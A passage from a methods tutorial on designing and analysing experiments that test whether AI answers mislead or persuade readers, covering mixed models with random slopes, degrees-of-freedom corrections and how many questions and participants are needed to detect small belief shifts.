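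The standard deviation of these 28 differences would be about 3.8 points if every headline had the same true shift, 5.5 if τ were 4, and 11.6 if τ were 11. With 28 headlines, the estimate of that standard deviation would be uncertain by about 14%, so it would easily distinguish a τ of 4 from 11 but might not clearly distinguish 4 from zero. Plotting the headlines individually, as Simonsohn recommends, would also show whether one or two of them produced most of the effect.

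The trivia data would provide a second estimate from a different kind of question. In both halves, some people saw only labels, which makes it possible to separate variation due to the questions from variation due to the answers. Variation in the labels' effect must come from the questions, and any additional variation in the explanations' effect comes largely from the texts.

A more direct method would be to test several deceptive answers to the same question. If Danry and colleagues had randomly assigned participants among all five of GPT-3's deceptive explanations for each headline, they could have measured how much answers to the same question differ and whether their filter selected the most convincing ones. This would have required no extra participants, but fewer people would have read each explanation.

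## Which statistical model supports a general claim

Two regressions on the same ratings can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model's answers mislead people. The table below shows invented results for the running example, with 50 readers for each answer. Each figure is the readers' average belief in a false claim.

| Question | Honest answer | Misleading answer | Belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
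| Medicine | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Loan | 52 | 55 | 3 |
| Helmet | 46 | 60 | 14 |
| History | 60 | 59 | −1 |
| Average | 47 | 53 | 6 |

### Building the model term by term

The simplest regression contains only the condition:

rating = β₀ + β₁X + e

X is ½ for a misleading answer and −½ for an honest one. β₀ is then the midpoint between the two groups' averages (50), and β₁ is the average belief shift (6). The residual, e, is the part of a single rating that the other terms don't explain, such as the effect of the reader's mood or a slip with the slider.

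Some people believe most claims more readily than others do, and the term P represents this tendency for each participant. In the running example each person gives only one rating, so the analyst can't separate P from e, and σ includes both. If the standard deviation were 15 points for P and 20 for e, σ would be √(15² + 20²) = 25 points.

Questions also differ in how believable their claims are. The midpoint for the medicine question is 34, 16 points below the overall midpoint, so its question term, Q, is −16. P and Q are *random intercepts* because each raises or lowers a rating by the same amount in both conditions.

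The random slope, S, is the difference between a question's own belief shift and the average shift. It multiplies X:

rating = β₀ + β₁X + P + Q + SX + e

If the averages in the table were exact, S would be +8 for the helmet question and −7 for the history question. In a real analysis, much of that spread would come from chance.

The last term, A, represents the peculiarities of one particular text, such as a vivid detail or an awkward sentence. Answers are *nested* in questions, because each text belongs to only one question. The full equation is

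rating = β₀ + β₁X + P + Q + SX + A + e.

Leaving A aside, the model gives 60 for the average reader of the misleading helmet answer. This is the sum of the overall midpoint (50), half the average shift (3), the helmet question's intercept (3) and half the helmet question's slope (4).

A question's true belief shift is therefore β₁ + S, plus the A of its misleading answer, minus the A of its honest answer. The item variance τ² is the sum of the variances of S and the two A terms.

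Judd and colleagues' full equation for participants and stimuli also has a slope for participants, because some people are easier to mislead than others. It has further terms for particular pairs of participant and question, such as a keen cyclist reading about helmets.

### Three analyses of the same ratings

An analyst could pool all 400 ratings and compare the two groups, add a random intercept for questions, or add both a random intercept and a random slope for questions. All three analyses estimate an average shift of 6 points but differ in how certain that estimate appears.

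| Analysis | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Chance of a shift this large if the true average is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all ratings | 2.7 | 0.7 to 11.3 | 3% |
| Random intercept for questions | 2.5 | 1.1 to 10.9 | 2% |
| Random intercept and slope for questions | 3.2 | −4.3 to 16.3 | 16% |

Adding only an intercept for each question makes the result look stronger. Pooling counts the differences in believability between the four claims as noise, and the intercepts remove them. For example, the medicine question's intercept of −16 lowers the ratings of both its answers equally, so it cancels out of the shift. Removing this noise improves the evidence for a conclusion about these four questions, but it doesn't make a conclusion about other questions any more reliable.

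The slope doesn't cancel, so if the model has no term for it, the variation in the shift from question to question ends up in the residual. The analysis then treats this variation as if it had averaged out over 400 independent ratings, although the study sampled only four questions.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) reports simulated experiments, each with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items, in which every item appeared in both conditions. The table shows how often three analyses gave a significant result when the true average effect was zero.

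| Analysis | 12 items | 24 items |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore items (the F₁ test) | 18% | 14% |
| Random intercepts only | 44% | 50% |
| Random intercepts and slopes | 6% | 6% |

Random intercepts did worse than the F₁ test, which ignores the items, because the F₁ test at least lets the effect differ between people. Part of the 44% therefore comes from leaving out the participants' slopes, a problem that can't arise when each person rates one answer. Barr and colleagues also let the slopes vary about as much as the noise in single ratings, whereas in the running example τ² is 16 and σ² is 625. The rates calculated earlier for the running example are 13% with 400 people and 63% with 10,000.

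You often can't tell from a methods section which model the researchers used. Barr and colleagues found 20 papers with mixed models in one psycholinguistics journal. Six gave no information about the random effects, and another six used random intercepts only. The phrase "a mixed model with random effects for participants and questions" could describe the model in either of the last two rows of the table.

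### Which slopes a layout can reveal

Researchers can estimate a slope only if the same question or participant appears in both conditions, with more than one rating in each.

| Layout | Slope for questions | Slope for participants |
|---|---|---|
| Each person rates one answer; each question has both versions | Yes | No |
| Each person rates many questions, some with misleading answers and some with honest ones; each question has both versions | Yes | Yes |
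| Each person rates many questions in one condition only; each question has both versions | Yes | No |
| Each condition has its own questions; each person sees both conditions | No | Yes |

In the last layout, which resembles Coleman's experiment with nouns and verbs, each question appears in only one version. Differences in believability between questions therefore don't cancel out, and here the random intercept for questions does support the general claim. A misleading answer would still work better on some of these questions than on others, but the data can't separate that variation, the random slope, from the intercept.

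Estimating every term in Judd and colleagues' complete equation requires each participant to respond to each item several times in both conditions. That is impossible for beliefs, because nobody can judge a claim afresh after reading a misleading answer about it. Their counterbalanced design comes close by having everyone judge every question, with half of the participants getting misleading answers to one half of the questions and the rest getting misleading answers to the other half.

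Judd and colleagues also warn about a mistake they have seen in published analyses. If everyone judges the same headlines but the analyst specifies headlines as nested within participants, the software treats each person's headlines as different ones, which amounts to ignoring the variation between headlines.

With only one honest and one misleading answer per question, the data can't separate S from A. This matters because a developer might respond to a misleading answer about helmets by having the model write another, which won't help if every answer about helmets misleads people.

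Using several answers of each kind per question would separate S from A, because differences in results between texts on the same question and in the same condition can come only from the texts or from chance. Suppose S and the two A terms each have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which gives a τ of 4. Five honest and five misleading answers for each of the four questions make 40 texts, so 400 participants provide ten readers per text. The variance of A is 2.3² = 5.3, but its estimate has a standard error of about 17. With 4,000 participants the standard error falls to 2.9, which is still more than half the variance. Separating S from A therefore takes a much larger study than estimating the average shift.

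### How many random effects to include

Barr and colleagues recommend the *maximal model*, which contains every random intercept and slope that the study's design allows. They argue that the design determines how ratings depend on one another, even when the sample is too small to show it. An analyst who keeps only statistically significant slopes will drop real ones for lack of data, most often in small studies. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of accented speech, describes the maximal and data-driven approaches as the two main ways to choose random slopes, and notes that random intercepts are uncontroversial.

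Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that the maximal model wastes power. They simulated reaction times for 50 people and 20 items, with a true effect of 25 milliseconds that did not vary between people or items. The maximal model detected the effect 36% of the time, compared with 46% for a model with only random intercepts.

Most of that gap arises because the maximal model's test was stricter. With no true effect, the maximal model gave false positives 3% of the time, and the simpler model 5%. If the simpler model's threshold were tightened to give 3% too, its power would be about 37% by a normal approximation, almost the same as the maximal model's. A better-calibrated significance test could therefore recover most of the lost power without removing the slopes.

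When slopes were present but small, Matuschek and colleagues chose among five models with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether a more complex model fits sufficiently better. They kept the more complex model if the p-value was below 20%, a more lenient threshold than 5%. This procedure had more power than the maximal model as long as the slopes' standard deviation was below about 40 milliseconds, and its false-positive rate was never much above the maximal model's highest. The advantage was larger with 30 people and 10 items. The researchers concede that not everyone will find the gain worth the effort, and say they are not proposing a new dogma.

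In their main simulation, a slope of 40 milliseconds is about two thirds of the standard error for a single item. In the running example, τ is four fifths of the standard error for a single question, so experiments on misleading answers may well have slopes close to the disputed size.

However, the running example has only four questions. In the invented data, the likelihood-ratio test would not be significant even at the 20% threshold, so the analyst would drop the slope and report the significant result from the intercept-only model. If the true τ were 4, the analyst would keep the slope in no more than about one study in five. Choosing a model by significance may be defensible with 20 items, but with four it usually results in the intercept-only model, which can't support a general claim.

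In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) object mainly to the number of parameters. A design with k combinations of conditions has k(k + 1)/2 variances and correlations to estimate for each random factor. A comparison of honest and misleading answers has k = 2 and needs three. An experiment with three factors of two levels each has k = 8 and needs 36 for participants and another 36 for items.

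Bates and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 56 people followed spoken instructions about 32 items. The maximal model took 39,004 iterations to fit, and they showed that the data couldn't support all of its parameters. They removed terms step by step until only three random effects remained, which were an intercept for participants, an intercept for items, and one slope for items. The conclusions about the experimental conditions stayed the same.

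The two positions are closer than they seem, because Barr and colleagues found that dropping the correlations between intercepts and slopes barely changed the false positive rate, and those correlations are most of what Bates and colleagues remove. For a two-condition study of misleading answers, a reasonable rule is to keep the question slope whenever the claim extends to other questions, even if the slope isn't significant, and to simplify the rest of the model.

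Researchers who test an interaction need a different slope. Suppose they ask whether a warning label reduces the belief shift, and every question appears with and without the label in both conditions. The slope must then let the label's effect on the shift vary between questions. In simulations with three factors, *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* found that omitting only the critical slope for participants gave false positives in 10% to 24% of cases, which was worse than the 7% to 20% with random intercepts alone.

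### When the item variance comes out as zero

In the invented data, the four shifts have a variance of 42. Chance alone would produce a variance of 5² = 25. Subtracting 25 from 42 gives an estimate of 17 for τ², so the estimate of τ is 4.1 points. If the observed variance is below 25, the subtraction gives a negative number, and the software reports an item variance of zero.

With a true τ of 4 and four questions, the random-slope model estimates τ as zero in 39% of studies. It then gives the same standard error as the random-intercept model, 2.5 points, and the analyst may wrongly believe that the result allows for differences between questions. Many programs warn of a "singular fit" in such cases. With 40 questions and the same 50 readers per answer, the estimate is zero in about 3% of studies.

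Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, studied this problem with simulated data on plants grouped by mountain, with two to eight mountains. They recommend starting with a mixed model however few groups there are, and switching to fixed effects if the fit is singular. They also found that the usual minimum number of groups varies by discipline (five to eight in ecology, 30 to 50 in sociology), and knew of no systematic analysis behind any of these rules. In a study of misleading answers, an analyst who switches to ordinary fixed effects for the four questions must narrow the claim to those questions.

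### Degrees of freedom

Even when the estimate of τ isn't zero, it is only a rough one if it comes from four questions. An analyst who calculates the standard error from the observed spread of the shifts has to widen the confidence interval to allow for this. The *degrees of freedom*, which measure how much information went into the estimate of the spread, are one less than the number of questions. With four questions, and so three degrees of freedom, the interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the average instead of 1.96. The multiplier is 2.78 for five questions, 2.26 for ten and 2.02 for 40.

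This is why the interval in the table of three analyses runs from −4.3 to 16.3. The earlier interval, from −0.3 to 12.3, is narrower because it was calculated as if τ were known.

The correction matters as much as the slope. If the true average shift is zero and an analyst divides the observed average by its question-based standard error but uses 1.96 as the cutoff, 14% of studies with four questions will give a false positive. The intercept-only model has a false-positive rate of 13%.

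When both participants and questions contribute error, the degrees of freedom have no exact value, so software often uses Satterthwaite's approximation. Readers can use the reported figure to check whether a test allows for differences between questions. If a study has four questions and its test of the average shift has 395 degrees of freedom, the test doesn't allow for them.

### Models that do not converge

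Software fits a mixed model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, and sometimes it fails to *converge* on a solution. According to Bates and colleagues, the usual cause is a model too complex for the data, not a poor algorithm. Barr and colleagues advise analysts to check first for errors in the data and for participants or items with very few ratings. If those aren't the cause, they recommend removing correlations between random effects, or even random intercepts, before removing the random slope for the effect being tested.

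*ManyBabies 3*, a study of rule learning in infants across many laboratories, specified in advance the order in which the team would remove random effects from its model. Fixing the order stops researchers from choosing whichever model gives a significant result. But the team planned to remove all the random slopes before any random intercept, so in the worst case it would end up with a model without random slopes, the kind that performed worst in simulations by Barr and colleagues.

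*The pleasure of effort* measured facial muscle activity during mental tasks. Models with slopes often failed to converge, so the researchers kept only the intercepts for participants. To check for false positives, they replaced the measurements with random numbers 5,000 times and refitted the model each time. About 5% of the results were significant, as intended. But the random numbers contained no differences between people in the size of the effect, so this check couldn't show what happens when people do differ. For an AI study, a more informative check would simulate ratings with an average shift of zero and a τ of 4 points, then count the significant results.

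### Yes/no outcomes

Some studies record only whether a participant accepted a false claim. The usual mixed model for such data is logistic, which models the logarithm of the odds of acceptance. Barr and colleagues note that these models converge less often because a yes or no carries less information than a rating, and that estimation is especially hard when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They think dropping unsupported slopes may be easier to justify here than with continuous ratings.

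The odds scale also changes what a slope means. Suppose a misleading answer multiplies the odds of believing a claim by 1.5 on every question. Belief that starts at 50% rises to 60%, but belief that starts at 10% rises only to about 14%. The logistic model then has no slope variance, although the shift in percentage points differs between questions. Researchers therefore have to specify the scale of their claim before they can say whether the effect varies.

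### Alternatives to a mixed model

Simpler methods can also support a general claim, as long as they count questions, not just ratings. The table shows several of them applied to the invented data.

| Method | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test on the four shifts | 3.2 | 3.18 | −4.3 to 16.3 |
| Cluster-robust errors, no correction | 2.8 | 1.96 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| Cluster-robust errors, corrected | 3.2 | 3.18 | −4.3 to 16.3 |
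| Random-effects meta-analysis, usual formula | 3.2 | 1.96 | −0.4 to 12.4 |

The t-test needs only the four shifts (8, 3, 14 and −1). Their standard deviation is 6.5, and dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 3.2. When each person rates one answer and every answer has the same number of readers, the t-test matches the random-slope model, unless that model estimates τ at zero. If each person rates many questions, the t-test, like Clark's F₂, doesn't account for some people being easier to mislead than others.

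Cluster-robust standard errors, which Danry and colleagues used, keep the ordinary regression but calculate its uncertainty from the differences between questions. They don't require the slopes to follow a particular distribution. But without a correction for the small number of questions, the invented data would appear to show that the model's answers mislead people in general.

A meta-analysis treats each question as a small study with its own shift and standard error, then estimates τ from how much the shifts differ. It suits data from several papers, or questions with very different numbers of readers. The usual formula for the confidence interval multiplies the standard error by 1.96, which is too small for four questions, but corrected versions exist. The same estimates give a range for the true shift on one further question, here about −11 to 23 points. That range is more useful than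 the interval for the average to a developer who wants to know what the next misleading answer might do.

Bayesian analysis combines the data with a *prior*, the probability given to each value of τ beforehand. *Bayesian linear mixed models using Stan* (Sorensen and Vasishth, 2015) explains how to fit such models with free software. Suppose that, based on earlier experiments, an analyst considers τ equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8 points, and has no prior opinion about the average shift. With the data from the four questions, the probabilities become 34%, 38% and 27%. These are still close to one third each, so four questions provide little information about τ. The 95% interval for the average shift runs from −1.1 to 13.1.

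That interval is narrower than the t-test's because the prior adds information that the data lack, so the interval's accuracy depends on whether the earlier experiments resemble the new one. A vague prior adds less information. Bates and colleagues found that models too complex for the data are still too complex in a Bayesian analysis with weak priors.

Researchers who don't want to assume a bell curve can use a randomization test. *Analyzing nested experimental designs* offers one for grouped data. A simple version for the four shifts treats each shift as equally likely to have had the opposite sign, and compares the observed average with the averages from all 16 combinations of signs. Even if all four answers had misled people, two of those combinations would give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value could never be below 2/16, or 12.5%. The test needs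 at least six questions before any result can be significant at the 5% level, however many people take part.

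## How many questions and participants a small belief shift requires

A study can use the right statistical model and still be too small to detect the shift. Researchers can estimate the size they need before recruiting anyone, because the precision of the average shift depends only on σ, τ, the number of participants N, and the number of questions m.

### Where the formula comes from

The earlier formula for the squared standard error, or variance, of the average shift applies when each person reads one answer. It follows in three steps:

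1. Each question has N/m participants, so N/(2m) people read each of its two answers. Testing a limited number of people gives the question's observed shift a variance of σ² × (2m/N + 2m/N) = 4mσ²/N.
2. The question's true shift also differs from the average over all questions in the population, which adds τ². The total for one question is τ² + 4mσ²/N.
3. The study averages m such shifts, which divides the variance by m and gives τ²/m + 4σ²/N.

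The number of questions cancels out of the second term, so spreading the same people over more questions reduces the precision of each question's estimate but not of the average.

More participants can't reduce the first term, so the standard error can't fall below τ/√m. That minimum is 2 points with four questions, 1 point with 16, and 0.4 points with 100.

### Why power stops rising

The floor on the standard error also limits power. In *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (2014), Westfall, Kenny and Judd examined five common designs. They found that when all participants respond to the same stimuli, adding participants typically moves power toward a maximum below 100%. That maximum depends on the stimuli and may be low. They made the same point about replications in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* (2015). A replication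 with thousands of new participants can still have little power if it reuses a short list of stimuli.

Judd and colleagues illustrate the ceiling on power with an effect of half a standard deviation, in a design where each stimulus appears in only one condition. If differences between stimuli make up 30% of the total variance, their formula gives a maximum power of about 20% with eight stimuli and 70% with 32, however many participants take part. They report that this surprises many researchers, who assume that enough participants will give any study adequate power.

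If the true average shift in the running example is 5 points, 400 participants give 52% power for a claim about the four tested questions. For a claim about the population of questions, with τ estimated from the data, power is only 20%, and unlimited participants would raise it to 41%. With unlimited participants, power would be 86% for eight questions and over 99% for 16.

### Sample sizes for shifts of 1 to 5 points

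A study has 80% power when the true shift is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. An estimate is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and 80% of estimates exceed that threshold when the true shift is another 0.84 standard errors above it.

With four questions and 400 people, the standard error is 3.2 points, so the smallest detectable shift is 9 points. With unlimited people, the standard error is 2 points and the smallest detectable shift is 2.8 × 2 = 5.6 points. Both figures treat τ as known. An analyst who estimates τ from four shifts needs a higher threshold (3.18 standard errors), and the estimated standard error varies from study to study. Together these raise the multiplier from 2.8 to about 4.3, so the smallest detectable shift becomes 13.6 points with 400 people and 8.5 with unlimited people.

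To detect a shift of Δ points, researchers need a variance of at most (Δ/2.8)². The number of participants is therefore

N = 4σ² / ((Δ/2.8)² − τ²/m).

For a 2-point shift, the variance can be at most 0.51. The questions alone contribute 16/m, where m is the number of questions, so the study needs at least 32. With exactly 32 questions, they contribute 0.50, which leaves so little of the permitted variance that the study would need about 245,000 participants. For a 1-point shift, the minimum is 126 questions.

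The table gives the number of participants for several combinations, with σ at 25 and τ at 4.

| Questions | 5-point shift | 3-point shift | 2-point shift | 1-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 10 | 1,600 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 20 | 1,050 | 7,200 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 40 | 900 | 3,300 | 22,700 | Impossible |
| 60 | 860 | 2,800 | 10,300 | Impossible |
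| 100 | 830 | 2,500 | 7,100 | Impossible |
| 200 | 800 | 2,300 | 5,800 | 52,600 |
| 500 | 790 | 2,200 | 5,200 | 26,200 |
| Unlimited | 780 | 2,200 | 4,900 | 19,600 |

Adding questions lowers the required number of participants most when a study is close to the minimum number of questions. For a 2-point shift, going from 60 to 100 questions lowers it by about 3,100, while going from 200 to 500 lowers it by about 600.

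The table uses the multiplier of 2.8 throughout, so its figures are somewhat too low. With the small-sample correction, detecting a 2-point shift takes at least 34 questions, and the required number of participants rises to 11,100 with 60 questions and to 7,400 with 100. The correction matters more when there are few questions. With ten questions, detecting a 5-point shift takes about 2,700 participants instead of 1,600.

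The 0.5% significance threshold in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* has a larger effect because it raises the multiplier from 2.8 to 3.65. Detecting a 2-point shift then requires at least 54 questions. The study requires about 74,000 people with 60 questions, or about 17,800 with 100 questions.

The correction can also change whether a researcher should add people or questions first. In the running example, with the correction, doubling the questions lowers the smallest detectable shift from 13.6 to 9.4 points, while doubling the people lowers it to 11.4. Doubling the questions helps more because extra questions also improve the estimate of τ. Without the correction, doubling the people would seem better, because people contribute 6.25 to the variance and questions contribute 4.

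Judd and colleagues provide a free web application for such calculations, but researchers need to check how it defines the variances. They code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so a question's slope in their model is half its belief shift. The slope variance for the running example is therefore 4, not 16. Entering 16 would make the minimum for a 2-point shift look like 126 questions instead of 32.

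### When small shifts also vary less

The minimum number of questions depends only on the ratio of τ to the average shift.

| τ divided by the average shift | Minimum questions | Minimum after the small-sample correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 32 | 34 |
| 4 | 126 | 128 |

In the few published experiments that allow an estimate, the ratio of τ to the average shift was between 0.4 and 1. If that range also holds for small effects, a 2-point shift would have a τ of at most 2, and ten questions could be enough. The 32-question requirement assumes that τ stays at 4 while the average shift falls to 2.

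If researchers weaken a misleading device, for example by adding a caveat to every answer, each answer's effect may shrink in proportion, and the ratio stays the same. But a small average can also come from a few very misleading answers among many harmless ones. In the earlier example, one answer in 17 is misleading and the ratio is 4. A random draw of a model's ordinary answers is more likely to resemble this mix.

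Overestimating τ when planning a study is a fairly minor mistake. With 60 questions, detecting a 2-point shift requires 5,600 people if τ is 2 and 10,300 if it is 4. Underestimating τ can leave a study with ten questions, too few to reach adequate power however many people take part.

### Several questions per participant

Suppose each person judges k questions, half with misleading answers and half with honest ones, and each question appears equally often in both versions. A person's general tendency to believe claims then cancels out, because it affects both halves equally. The variance of the average shift becomes

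τ²/m + ω²/N + 4σₑ²/(kN).

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of single ratings after removing each person's general tendency, and ω (omega) is the standard deviation across people of how far misleading answers move them. The next table shows the study size needed to detect a 2-point shift with 60 questions. It uses 20 points for σₑ, as in the earlier division of σ, and an assumed 10 points for ω.

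| Questions per participant | Participants | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,300 | 10,300 |
| 2 | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| 10 | 1,070 | 10,700 |
| 20 | 740 | 14,800 |

Having each person judge ten questions cuts the number of participants needed by almost 90%. *Statistical Power of Within and Between-Subjects Designs in Economic Experiments* (2014) reports the same kind of reduction in simulated experiments. Designs that put each person in one condition needed four to eight times as many people as designs that put each person in both.

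The saving slows after that, because more ratings per person don't reduce ω²/N. Even with unlimited questions per person, the study would need about 410 people. Doubling the number of people halves both of the last two terms in the formula, whereas doubling the ratings per person halves only the last. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint*, which compares research traditions across branches of psychology, also concludes that adding people increases power more than adding trials.

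*Power contours* (2019) plots such trade-offs as lines on a chart of participants against trials. Every point on a line has the same power, so the last three rows of the table would all lie on one line. The paper's web application can also find the cheapest point on a line, given an assumed cost of recruiting each person, though its developers advise using this feature cautiously.

Collecting more ratings on the same questions cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions. Simulations in *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language* (2024) show this for an online experiment in which each participant was tested in both conditions. With 90 items, 45 participants gave a power above 80%, while reaching that level with 40 items took 55 to 60 participants. With 20 items, power stayed below 60% even with 96 participants.

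These calculations assume that an AI answer shifts a person's belief as much on the tenth question as on the first. If people grow suspicious along the way, the study will give a precise estimate of a smaller shift than a single answer causes.

### A belief measured before and after

Researchers can also reduce noise by asking people to rate their belief before they read the answer as well as after. How much this helps depends on the correlation r between the two ratings among people who read the same answer.

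Subtracting the first rating from the second multiplies the participant term, 4σ²/N, by 2(1 − r). This is an improvement only if r is above 0.5. Including the first rating in the regression as a predictor multiplies the term by 1 − r², which is never worse. For a 2-point shift, 60 questions and one answer per person, the required numbers are:

| Correlation | Analyze the change | Use the first rating as a predictor |
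|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14,400 | 9,300 |
| 0.5 | 10,300 | 7,700 |
| 0.7 | 6,200 | 5,200 |

The first rating doesn't lower the minimum number of questions, because it removes differences between people but doesn't change the true shift for each question. People who have just rated their belief may stick to that rating to appear consistent, so a study with two ratings could find a smaller shift than readers experience in ordinary use.

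### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose researchers want to know whether model A's answers mislead people more than model B's. They put the same m questions to both models and randomly assign half of the participants to each model's answers. They don't need honest answers for this, because differences in how believable the claims are affect both groups equally. If the shifts caused by each model's answers have a standard deviation of τ across questions, and the two models' shifts have a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the difference is

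2τ²(1 − ρ)/m + 4σ²/N.

If the correlation ρ is high, both models give misleading answers to the same questions, and most of the item variance cancels when the models are compared. In the political persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, about a third of the combined variance came from the issues and the rest from individual messages. If two models share only the variance from the issues, ρ is about one third, and detecting a 2-point difference between them takes at least 42 questions, compared with 32 for a 2-point shift caused by one model. With 100 questions, detecting that difference takes about 8,400 people. If ρ were 0.8, the minimum would be 13 questions.

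Using several answers from each model to each question reduces the number of questions needed, because the peculiarities of individual answers average out. Under the same assumptions, five answers per question from each model lower the minimum from 42 questions to nine, before the small-sample correction. For a single model, five misleading and five honest answers per question would lower the minimum for a 2-point shift from 32 questions to 15. Generating more answers may be easier than finding more questions. The gain would be smaller if a model's answers to the same question were very similar.

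### Simulating a study before running it

The formulas assume balanced groups, a continuous rating and a single comparison. For other designs, researchers can estimate power by simulation:

1. Draw m questions, giving each a true shift from a bell curve with the assumed average and τ.
2. Draw N participants, assign them to answers, and generate their ratings.
3. Fit the planned statistical model and record whether the average shift is significant.
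4. Repeat these steps at least 1,000 times with new questions and new participants. The share of significant results is the estimated power.
5. Change m and N until the power reaches 80%.

A simulation has to draw new questions each time to support a general claim. Suppose it tests a 2-point average shift with four questions and 10,000 people. If every question has a shift of exactly 2 points and the model has no random slope, the simulated power is 98%. If the shift varies across questions with a τ of 4 and the model includes a random slope, the power is about 11%.

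A power estimate can use existing data instead of invented questions. *Open-bigrams as orthographic processing units in Arabic*, a study of word recognition, estimated its power at 93% by repeatedly taking random subsets of its own data, each with 21 of the 28 words and 120 of the 160 participants. Sampling words as well as people is better than sampling people alone, but any two subsets of 21 words share at least 14, so the simulation shows less variation than new sets of words would. The estimate is also for the comparison that the researchers expected to show the strongest effect.

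### A power simulation for AI answers

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used simulation to plan an experiment on whether the detail and confidence of AI answers affect how far people change their minds. They took 120 factual claims from a dataset based on real search questions and 120 opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. For each claim or opinion, a language model wrote versions with low or high detail and low, medium or high confidence. Detailed versions had at least two citations, facts and statistics. Low-confidence versions used hedges such as "I'm not sure", and high-confidence versions used words such as "undoubtedly".

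The 304 participants each judged 12 claims and 12 opinions, with two claims and two opinions for each combination of detail and confidence. They rated each statement from 0 to 100, read the AI's answer, and rated it again. They couldn't choose 50, so they had to take a side. The study measured how far participants moved towards the AI's position, not whether the AI deceived them, because its answers to factual claims were always correct and its comments on opinions supported the participant half the time.

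On average, people moved 15.4 points towards the AI on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. The next table shows the estimated effects of the answers' features. The effect of detail is for low-confidence answers, and the effects of confidence are for answers with little detail.

| Comparison | Difference in movement towards the AI | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| High instead of low detail | 3.7 points | 1.2 |
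| Medium instead of low confidence | 5.8 points | 1.2 |
| High instead of low confidence | 3.4 points | 1.2 |

Wu and colleagues also analyzed how often people switched sides. High detail multiplied the odds of switching by about 2.4 and medium confidence by about 2.1, while high confidence had no significant effect. Detail and confidence did not interact significantly in either analysis.

To choose the sample size, the researchers first fitted a logistic mixed model to a pilot study of 57 people to predict whether a person would switch to the AI's side. They replaced the pilot's estimated effects with values they considered plausible on the log-odds scale: 0.8 for confidence, 0.6 for detail and −0.6 for the interaction. They then simulated studies with 100 to 500 participants and aimed for 300, which gave more than 80% power for all three effects.

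The assumed main effects were realistic, as the full study estimated 0.76 for medium confidence and 0.87 for detail. Replacing the pilot's estimates was also sensible, because estimates from 57 people would have been very uncertain. The study's power to detect the interaction is more doubtful. A rough calculation from the published standard errors of 0.18 gives a standard error of about 0.25 for the interaction, and around 65% power to detect an effect of −0.6, so the lack of a significant interaction is weak evidence that there is none. The simulation's power estimate may have differed because it used one effect for confidence, while the final analysis compared medium and high confidence separately with low.

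The simulated studies varied the number of participants but kept the number of claims fixed. The model had random intercepts for people and claims but no random slopes, so detail and confidence had the same effect on every claim, on the log-odds scale. Even if each simulated study drew new claims, they would have differed only in how often people switched, so the simulation could not have revealed a floor.

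In this study the omission probably matters little, because 240 claims and opinions are a large sample. If the effect of detail varied between them with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error would rise only from 1.16 to about 1.19. With only four claims, the same simulation would have badly understated the standard error.

Wu and colleagues planned the study around people switching sides, and their measure of how far beliefs moved was too noisy to detect very small effects. With a standard error of 1.16, the smallest detectable effect of detail in low-confidence answers is 3.2 points, despite 7,296 pairs of ratings. That standard error implies that individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 29 points around the model's predictions. This is more than the 25 points assumed for single ratings in the running example, even though participants were asked for their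 beliefs beforehand, perhaps because people who switched sides often moved across much of the scale.

### A random subset of a large pool

Wu and colleagues used 240 statements, but each participant judged only 24. Statisticians call this *planned missingness*, because the researchers decide in advance which ratings each person won't give. This lets researchers use many questions without tiring the participants.

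In the earlier study, 1,070 people each judge ten questions. If everyone judges the same ten, the smallest detectable shift is 3.8 points, or 4.3 after the small-sample correction. Drawing each person's ten at random from a larger pool lowers it to 2 points with 60 questions and about 1.6 with 240, without adding people or ratings. The analysis needs an intercept for each question, because one person may happen to get misleading answers to the more believable claims.

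Judd and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of responses per person, giving each participant different stimuli always gives more statistical power than giving everyone the same ones. In their example, 30 people who give 15 responses each could cover 450 stimuli instead of 15. If 450 is too many to prepare, the researchers can divide the participants into three groups of ten and give each group its own 15 stimuli, 45 in total.

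*Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022) used simulated data to test designs in which each person rates only some of the stimuli. Earlier simulations had suggested that detecting small effects may take more than 100 stimuli, and judging that many can make people tired or distracted. The researchers varied how many stimuli each person rated and how many people, on average, rated each stimulus. Two common ways of fitting mixed models, one of them Bayesian, gave reliable estimates and kept adequate power even when a substantial share of the ratings was missing.

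*AffectCity* (2026), a study of building façades, used this design. Its 85 participants each gave 15 ratings, for a total of 1,275, and each of the 86 façades received at least 12. The study cites simulation work that found 12 ratings per stimulus and 80 to 100 participants generally enough to detect medium-sized effects. A study of this size couldn't reliably detect a small belief shift. With the values of σₑ, ω and τ used above, it could detect shifts of about 4.5 points or more.

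### Observations per condition

Some researchers plan by the total number of ratings instead. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments in which each person responds to many stimuli. Forty people who each respond to 40 stimuli per condition would provide that many. Brysbaert and Stevens checked 21 experiments from ten recent articles and found that only one met this standard.

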